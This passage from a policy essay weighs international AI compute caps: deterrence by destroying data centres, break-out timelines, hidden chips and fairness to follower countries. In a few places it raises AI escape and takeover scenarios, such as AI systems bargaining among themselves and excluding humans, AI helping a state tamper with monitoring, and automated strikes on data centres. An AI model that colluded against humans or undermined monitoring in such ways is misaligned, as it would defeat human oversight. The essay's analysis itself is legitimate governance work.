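The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan had a similar debate about nuclear weapons, which Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) summarises. Waltz thought the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries was better than the alternatives, provided it happened slowly, because states that can destroy each other behave carefully. Sagan thought each new nuclear state made a disaster more likely, through an accident, a miscalculation or a flawed military organisation. The post calls this an unfair fight, because a single disaster would be enough to prove Waltz wrong.

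AI fits Waltz's reasoning less well than nuclear weapons do. A country with a few warheads that would survive an attack can deter a country with thousands, because even a few could destroy the larger power's cities. Nobody knows whether a slightly weaker AI system could similarly deter a stronger one. Waltz's argument also requires slow spread, which is hard to achieve under a low ceiling because many developers could reach it at once.

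Nuclear history is better evidence for a stable balance between two powers than for one among thirty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Boudreaux's argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. In that case, the balance gave the leaders a reason to hold everyone else back.

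*The Polarity Problem* applies the idea of balance to the AI systems themselves. Suppose each superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If many exist, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. With thirty independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 96 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if only one exists.

However, developers who caught up by copying one another's methods may all make the same mistake, so their systems might not be independent. The friendly systems would also be outnumbered nine to one. A commenter under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expects the most powerful systems to bargain with each other and leave humans out.

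Companies can also restrain one another in less dramatic ways. Kokotajlo expects that under Plan A, when a company asks regulators to approve a new model, its rivals will be eager to show that the model is dangerous, so regulators will hear both sides. This works only if the rivals can see the research. Outsiders see little of it now, according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by an employee of the evaluator METR. METR recently questioned AI companies for a report on the risk of losing control of their systems. It had to justify each question in advance, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the material. A friend of the blogger compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the staff whether they know of any unlocked doors.

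Full publication under Plan A would even let outsiders repeat the companies' experiments. The blogger thinks this would make it almost trivial to check whether companies follow an agreed rule, but concedes that publication would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China.

Plan A could also reduce people's privacy. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan's monitoring equipment would make it technically easy for governments to read most of what people send to AI systems. Only 100,000 H100s worldwide would offer full privacy, and if most businesses and political campaigns depended on AI, governments could watch nearly everything they did. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a full shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how it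 was trained. He added that the plan would still work if it allowed far more private use. Without that change, though, the plan would reduce companies' control over AI partly by giving governments more.

### Threats against data centres

The balance also needs a way to stop a developer that ignores criticism. Plan A's method is *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which the United States and China can each destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. If the deal collapsed, both would have roughly as many chips as when it began, instead of racing with everything they had added.

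The plan has two ways to make this possible. Chips could require a regular code from the rival country and stop working without it. The two countries could also build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. Kokotajlo expects that staff would wreck the chips before the rival arrived, which would have the same effect. The host countries might receive money, part ownership and the ability to see what the data centres were doing. Destroying data centres is supposed to be too damaging for a government to do over a trade dispute, but less frightening than letting a rival build superintelligence alone.

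An older proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to achieve dominance, with or without a treaty. A state might begin with spying and cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes. To keep this from causing a war, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain their likely responses in advance, place data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

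| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Plan A's compute destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat | To retaliate after a nuclear attack | To sabotage a dangerous project before it succeeds | To destroy all the rival's new data centres |
| Does it need an agreement? | No | No, though inspections would help | Yes |
| What the state stands to lose by acting | Little, since it is already under nuclear attack | Whatever its rival destroys in return | Its own new data centres, if the rival responds |

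A simple calculation shows how strong such a threat has to be. Suppose a state gains G if its break-out succeeds and loses L if its rivals stop it, both compared with obeying the cap. The state has reason to obey if the chance that rivals stop it, q, satisfies

q > G / (G + L)

Rivals need to succeed more than 50 per cent of the time if the gain equals the loss, and more than 90 per cent of the time if the gain is nine times the loss.

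This is a difficulty for MAIM, because L may be small. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the racing state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it also refused to negotiate, other states would be justified in taking stronger action. Compute destruction makes L much larger, because the state loses data centres that serve its whole economy.

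### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

Rivals stop a break-out only if they notice it in time, can destroy the data centres and choose to do so. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, the chance q that they stop it is 73 per cent, which deters a state only if its gain from succeeding is less than 2.7 times its loss from being stopped. At 80 per cent each, q is 51 per cent, which deters a state only if the gain is barely larger than the loss, or smaller.

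Tom Davidson raises doubts about all three in a critique for Forethought. The state breaking out could tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps with help from millions of expert-level AI systems. It could secretly disable the shutdown codes and fly in troops to defend its data centres. It could also copy its best models and research elsewhere before the data centres were destroyed. He suggests programming AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, and keeping each country's military away from its own data centres abroad.

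Davidson is most worried about whether China would choose to destroy American data centres after an American break-out. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it knows the other would retaliate. The same reasoning would persuade China to hold back, since it would then lose its own data centres. To prevent a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and the United States could do the same in return. By that stage of Plan A, these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

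China would also end up further behind if each country destroyed the other's data centres. Plan A narrows the American advantage in compute, but both countries would keep some chips in storage, in the same proportions as before the deal, and the threat doesn't cover those. With only the stored chips left, the United States would again have ten times as much compute as China.

Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and thinks they should be. A government that expected a rival to take over the world would accept them, and could use tariffs or other ordinary pressure against anything less alarming. He concedes that governments might hold back if a break-out seemed probably safe.

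To prevent hesitation, Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. But false alarms would then be very dangerous. If the systems wrongly detected a violation by any given developer on one day in 10,000, there would be about one false alarm in ten years with three developers and about eleven with thirty.

Extra countries at the frontier could make the threat more credible. If three rivals each had an independent 50 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one did would be 88 per cent. However, each might hope that another would act and bear the consequences. The countries would also have trouble deciding where to put their data centres. If Europe caught up, Davidson expects that some of its data centres would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States alone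 could no longer stop a European break-out, and China and Europe could break out together.

### An alarm less clear than a missile launch

An AI breakthrough, unlike a missile launch, may happen inside an ordinary data centre with no visible sign. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, although new algorithms may matter just as much. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had relied on better methods.

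States could therefore miss a real breakthrough, or attack over something harmless. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might think China was about to build superintelligence. Each side would know that the other might make this mistake, which would give both a reason to strike first. Arnold adds that watching many laboratories is harder than watching a few, and counts at least a dozen in the United States alone that work on frontier models. Any spying good enough to reveal a dangerous project would probably also reveal trade secrets, so the target would try hard to prevent it.

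MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees that states can't be expected to stand by while a rival builds superintelligence. But it considers the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do draw a red line, at a large group of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They also think deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive, yet nobody has tested the threat by shutting down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through regular talks, and minor sabotage could serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most forecasts allow months or years between fully automated research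 and superintelligence, which leaves time to respond.

The power grid is only a loose comparison, because everyone would notice if it failed, while governments may disagree about whether anything has happened with AI. AI systems take over research gradually, so there may be no particular day on which they cross the line.

A compute cap gives governments a clearer signal because inspectors can count a training run's operations and compare them with a fixed number. Plan A would also have data centres publish their research logs continuously. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, who might be fooled and would leave a company unobserved for weeks. But counting operations would not reveal a dangerous new method that stayed below the cap.

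### How long a break-out takes

If a developer already has enough chips, it can exceed the cap without building anything. If a large training run achieves 40 per cent of an H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second, a developer with 100,000 of them has

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

| Size of the training run | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s | With 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
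| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |

These times exclude preparation, such as collecting data and running experiments, but a developer could do much of that legally while still under the cap.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and nobody controls the chips. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run at 100 times the cap in about a month, so monthly inspections might not catch the run until it had finished. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same company would need more than nine months to reach even 10 times the cap. A higher cap gives more warning, but the models it permits are already more dangerous.

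The warning time gets shorter as developers buy more chips. The largest known data centre, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, could already complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 41 days. If its owner's stock of chips grew fourfold a year, the same run would take about ten days after one year and less than three days after two.

Without control of the chips, the cap limits only what developers agree to do with them. If one developer breaks the cap, the others are protected only if they can notice and respond. A rival with as many chips and equally good methods could start its own run ten days later and finish ten days later. But a rival with a ninth of the chips would need about a year for the 41-day run. The threat of copying a break-out therefore works as a deterrent only between developers with similar numbers of chips, and carrying it out leaves them all above the ceiling.

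Governments can make a break-out take longer by controlling the chips, as they would under the MIRI agreement, or they can rely on the threat to destroy the chips, as in Plan A.

Hidden chips would escape both kinds of control. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who fears a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips should fear having no deal even more. If such a cluster could produce superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies, with far more chips, could probably do it in a few months. This is a good argument for a deal, but the deal could still fail, because a fixed ceiling prevents the legal projects from using their extra chips for larger runs to stay ahead of the hidden one.

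### Equal models and unequal power

Even if a ceiling makes two countries' models equally capable, the country with more chips can be more powerful because it can run more copies. Parrack estimates a ninefold US advantage in compute. With equally good models, the United States could therefore run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy or armed forces. It could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still have more left for other work.

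The advantage grows if both countries do the same amount of research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research, while the United States has 9 units and also uses half a unit for research. China then has 0.5 units left to run its models and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. If three American companies each used half a unit for research instead of sharing one project, the United States would still have 15 times as much.

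Extra chips also speed up research. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and might do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. A company with this advantage could move ahead again through better methods, even if both companies obeyed the same compute cap.

Americans may find these figures reassuring, because they suggest that the United States could let Chinese models catch up and remain much stronger. But they weaken the claim that near-equals would check one another. China would have equal models but a ninth of the AI workforce, which might not be enough to deter the United States. It could be enough if the most dangerous uses of AI, such as a major cyberattack, needed only a few copies of a model.

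Plan A would make the two countries much more equal, and Forethought's Davidson sees a danger in that too. If the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today, because it would have nearly caught up in compute, learned the published methods and kept its industrial strength. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single dictator ruling the world. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship, but he would like a version that preserves more of the present balance between the two countries.

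### When the balance would hold

Governments must be able to notice a break-out, decide what to do and act before it gives anyone a decisive lead. This may be realistic if the break-out requires a 41-day training run and inspectors are watching the data centre, but it is much less so for the explosions Davidson fears, which could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day by 2040. Plan A's balance would therefore be strongest in its early years, unless governments limited the growth in chips or could reliably destroy them.

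They must also keep believing that a break-out is dangerous enough to justify what it would take to stop it. If other countries saw that belief weaken, the threat could stop deterring them before anyone broke the agreement.

The balance probably works best with many companies but few governments. Having many companies makes it harder for any one of them to gain extreme power, and gives the public more experts with a motive to expose dangerous research. But companies can't legally destroy a competitor's data centre, so they depend on governments to enforce the limit. If there are two or three governments rather than ten, each can see whom it has to watch and who will respond, and alliances and false alarms are much easier to manage.

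Even a stable balance between governments would not deter terrorists, who have no data centres to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore combines deterrence between great powers with strict controls to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI away from terrorists. Under this approach, several states could remain near the frontier, but openly releasing the most dangerous models would still be unacceptable.

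## Whether it is fair to bind followers as tightly as leaders

Even if two or three governments kept the balance, almost every other country would have to obey the cap. Those countries would give up something the leaders have already had, and many would think this unfair. No government has yet had to accept or reject a compute cap, so the evidence about governments' views comes from arguments over chip exports, access to AI and the slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed in September.

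### What the leaders keep

A cap applies only from the day it takes effect, so companies that trained large models before then keep the models, the revenue from them and the chips. How much this matters depends on how high the cap is. The costs below are scaled up from MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column assumes that the cap stays fixed and efficiency grows three- to sixfold a year.

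| Ceiling (FLOP) | Cost of one run at the ceiling | Compute of a leader's existing 10²⁶ FLOP model | Time until a run at the ceiling matches that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1 million | 100 times the ceiling | 2.6 to 4.2 years |
| 10²⁵ | $10 million | 10 times the ceiling | 15 to 25 months |
| 10²⁶ | $100 million | At the ceiling | None |
| 10²⁷ | $1 billion | A tenth of the ceiling | None |

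Many followers could afford to train up to a low compute ceiling, but the ceiling would keep them from matching the leaders' old models for years, or forever if it fell as fast as methods improved. If the ceiling were set at the frontier, a follower could match those models if it could find $100 million. In both cases the leader would still have more chips and more customers.

Mithun MK (2026) makes this objection while supporting a pause. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an article in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*, Mithun MK urges India to open talks with the United States and China on a temporary agreement with outside inspectors and a fixed review date, but warns that without wider access to AI, a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

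China's government has a more specific grievance. Amodei's September essay called for a global slowdown and for cooperation with China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also urged the US government to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of Chinese hands. China would have slowed down alongside a rival that was trying to keep it behind. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.

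This was not a refusal to accept limits. In July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in the same speech he opposed placing one country's security above that of others, and called for help for poorer countries to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". A limit that applied equally to American companies would fit those principles much better than export controls do.

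The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them and forbids all other members to acquire any. India called this discriminatory, never signed, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. But almost every other country joined, partly because the treaty promised access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could probably survive some unfairness too, though a single capable country that stayed out could do a lot of damage.

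### The same number at different prices

A uniform cap limits every developer to the same number of operations, but it can burden some far more than others. If a safety case and audits cost $5 million, they add 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run and 50 per cent to that of a $10 million run. A leader that can't train a larger model can still use its spare chips to serve more customers, whereas a start-up with few chips and no customers may have nothing to sell until it trains a better model.

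Open-weight developers would suffer most if regulators also banned them from publishing models near the ceiling. They would lose their entire means of distributing the models they had, whereas a closed company would lose the chance to build a bigger one.

A limit can also start to hold a country back later. The Biden administration's chip export rule put Portugal in the middle group of countries, which had a capped allowance of chips. The analyst Antonia Hmaidi told Euronews (2025) that Portugal wouldn't be buying big data centres yet, but might be in five years. She called it "a little short-sighted" to choose countries by how advanced their AI industries were.

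Seventeen members of the European Union were in that group. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) reports that members complained the rule divided the EU's single market into tiers. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission wrote in a joint statement that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

In a reply published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, the Polish government said it had told American officials that the decision should change in Poland's favour. In the Polish Information Technology Society's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), three industry groups called the rule an unpleasant surprise and asked for Poland to join the top group. Industry experts also warned that restrictions could push countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened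 by U.S. chip export limits* (2025).

The Polish groups wanted Poland ranked higher and did not ask Washington to abolish the ranking. Poland's allowance was about 50,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a few months, so the limit would have blocked very little of what Polish companies were about to do. The groups seem to have minded that Poland was ranked below its neighbours, and that this might harm it later. This suggests that even close allies would resent a lower cap for followers.

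### Countries that did little to create the risk

A few companies in a few countries built the models that make a cap seem necessary. Other countries can fairly complain that they are being asked to give up a route to development because of a danger they did not create. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, signed a declaration on AI. According to D'Auria, writing for the group's Brazilian presidency, the declaration gives all countries the right to develop AI as well as use it, regardless of their stage of economic development.

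Governments took a softer line at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States and China. They recognised the importance of affordable AI resources in "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". They also took note of the voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The declaration does not limit training or oblige anyone to share a model.

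India emphasises using AI. In November its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, repeated the aim of making India the world's "AI application capital", according to Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) consider wider adoption a more immediate concern for India than the frontier. But India is also building its own computing capacity and models, as Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) describes, so it would lose something if a cap kept them weak.

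The objection is that followers would lose both development and independence, but a cap affects the two differently. In Uganda, the former Google scientist Ernest Mwebaze adapted Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight model, to give farmers advice in local languages, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026).

Projects like this need little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Adapting a model of 30 billion parameters with 10 billion tokens would therefore take

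6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do this in about three days, and even MIRI's draft agreement would allow it without reporting or approval. Aguirre's plan would be stricter in one respect, because the developer would have to count the original model's compute as well and might have to register.

Uganda could therefore keep developing useful AI under a very low cap, but it would depend on models trained by others. Joshi (2026) argues in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most countries, though they needn't depend on the United States or China. For most of them, the cap would remove a distant possibility, while India, France or South Korea would lose much more.

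### A lawsuit over the leaders' slowdown

Some of the leaders' customers have objected to a slowdown for a different reason. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying US subscribers. Amodei had published the essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly supported it the same day. The plaintiffs allege that this amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, and that subscribers would get less for their money.

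Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint traces the coordination to the July letter from AI company employees. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

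Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. A court would have to decide whether an essay and some approving posts count as an agreement.

The suit concerns only the leaders. A private slowdown among them wouldn't bind followers, so it would let followers catch up, as would any cap on leaders alone. But if fear of such suits stops companies from coordinating privately, they will need a law or a waiver to slow down together. Legislators would have to decide whether a law also bound followers, and followers could object before it passed.

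### Why the danger is the same whoever trains the model

Supporters of a uniform cap reply that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on who trained it or how late they started. A follower's model can help a terrorist or escape control just as a leader's can. Countries with no AI industry would also suffer from a disaster caused by either, so they have an interest in a cap that works everywhere.

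Environmental treaties are often more generous to latecomers. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used few ozone-damaging chemicals ten extra years to comply, and richer countries set up a fund to help them. This was reasonable because the damage depends on the world's total emissions, so deeper cuts in rich countries could make up for later ones in poor countries. But if someone trains a dangerous AI model in a country with a higher compute limit, stricter limits elsewhere don't cancel the danger.

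Countries that are far behind could catch up if they were exempt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably reach their level within a couple of years.

But if it would be too dangerous for an Indian company to train a certain model, it may also be too dangerous for an American company to keep running an equally capable one. MIRI can answer that people have already used the existing models and know roughly what they do, while a new run with better methods might produce something more capable. This is a good reason to forbid the new run, but it doesn't justify letting only the leaders benefit from the existing models.

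### The guaranteed tie

A uniform ceiling also gives followers a parity with the leader that they might never achieve in open competition. Plan A expects China to sign partly because it is behind, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor", as Scott Alexander puts it at Astral Codex Ten. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. On this view, the United States has more reason to complain than China.

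Being allowed the same maximum training run as the leader is worth much less to a country that can't reach that limit. A developer whose largest run is 10²³ FLOP needs five years to reach 10²⁶ if its compute grows fourfold a year, or ten if it only doubles. Even then, it would match the leader only in the size of its training runs. The leader could still run more copies of its models and keep its best methods secret.

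So the reply is much more convincing for China than for Uganda or Portugal. It is also weaker when the ceiling is well below the leaders' existing models, because followers would then match the leaders only on new models.

### Fairness and convergence

A cap could treat leaders and followers in three basic ways. The times come from the earlier example, in which the leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, the follower with 10²⁵, and the follower's compute grows fourfold a year.

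| Rule | Who could call it unfair | Do followers catch up in compute? |
|---|---|---|
| The same cap for everyone, at 10²⁶ | Followers, because leaders keep their chips, revenue and old models | Yes, after 1.7 years |
| A lower cap for followers | Followers, because they face the tighter limit after doing less to create the risk | No |
| Leaders frozen while followers rise | Leaders, because rivals may grow and they may not | Yes, after 1.7 years, and they overtake unless the rule stops them |

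Followers would most resent the only rule here that prevents them from catching up. Freezing the leaders looks fairest to followers and lets them catch up fully. If the rule then stops followers at the leaders' level, it becomes a uniform cap. Governments that adopt a uniform cap at today's frontier have therefore accepted convergence, whether or not they chose the cap for fairness.

A cap becomes fairer when it lets more countries build frontier models. People who expect a stable balance among many countries at the cap see no conflict between this fairness and safety, but people who fear proliferation think each additional country adds to the danger. The second group could instead try to share what the models produce without spreading the ability to build them.

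### What the proposals offer

Most cap proposals contain little of this. Scholefield and colleagues left global inequality out of their review of AI treaty proposals because the proposals were not directly applicable to it. Some do include partial remedies:

| Remedy | Where it appears | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to existing models | Plan A, Scher and colleagues, MAGIC | Plan A makes models available worldwide; Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses; MAGIC shares discoveries, starting with fields such as medicine |
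| Shared revenue | Plan A | Gives other countries a share of the wealth AI creates |
| Data centres abroad | Plan A | Puts some on other countries' territory |
| Exemptions for narrow systems | Scher and colleagues, Aguirre | Scher and colleagues allow exemptions above the cap; Aguirre has lighter rules below it |
| Votes for other countries | Miotti's 2023 draft treaty | All members review the cap at least once a year |
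| Limits on existing models | Scher and colleagues, Miotti's 2023 draft treaty, Aguirre | Restrict further training, possession and use, or running speed |

Access answers much of the complaint about development, since a country can use a good model in its schools, hospitals and businesses without having trained it. But whoever controls the model can withdraw it. A foreign hospital that relied on Claude Fable 5 would have had no say when the US government restricted access to it in June. Open-weight models solve this problem because nobody can withdraw them, but that also makes them the worst choice for a dangerous model. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the weights of models that regulators consider safe and offer stronger models through contracts that guarantee access.

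**Shared revenue** would be small today. A 5 per cent levy on an AI industry earning $200 billion a year would raise $10 billion, or about $1.50 for each person outside the United States and China. The sums could be enormous in the future Plan A describes, where a yearly dividend for each citizen, presumably each American, rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander promises other countries a share but doesn't say how large. He calls such benefits "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Countries that gave up their own AI programmes would want a firmer commitment.

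Data centres abroad would bring jobs and income to the countries that host them. But Plan A puts some of them there so that a rival superpower can seize them. A host country would therefore be accepting a possible military target, and it wouldn't control the models inside.

**Exemptions for narrow systems** are probably the easiest remedy to agree on, since a weather model or a tool for reading X-rays adds little to the risk. They help less than they once did, because developers now build many specialised tools on general models. Countries would also need permission to adapt those models. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training leaves plenty of room for that.

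Giving followers votes would address the complaint that the leaders decide everything. Mithun MK argues that countries outside the frontier deserve a say before they absorb the disruption. In Plan A, these countries are "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Scher and colleagues expect that their two-member council might later admit states with significant power or particular influence over AI development. The Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking machines, might get a seat on that basis, but Uganda wouldn't. Giving every country a veto would make the cap almost impossible to adjust, so requiring a majority of developing countries to agree, as in the Montreal Protocol, is more workable.

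**Limits on existing models** would restrict the systems that leaders could otherwise keep. Miotti's 2023 draft goes furthest. It prohibits the possession and use of systems above its ceiling, and its text doesn't distinguish old models from new ones. This would treat leaders and followers equally, but millions of people would lose tools they rely on, and inspectors still couldn't confirm that every copy was gone.

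A narrower limit would let companies keep selling their old models but stop them from using those models for capabilities research. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and a leader has a model trained with 10²⁶. The leader couldn't legally train another like it, but it could use that model to find better methods much faster than a follower could. Barring this use would remove an unfair advantage and slow the improvements that weaken the cap, without giving any follower a dangerous model.

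The caps would also hinder safety research, which benefits from the strongest models available. Regulators could permit that work if outside researchers, including some from follower countries, could take part and see the results. But they would have to monitor chips as closely as they would to enforce a cap on research compute, and companies would have an incentive to describe capabilities research as safety work.
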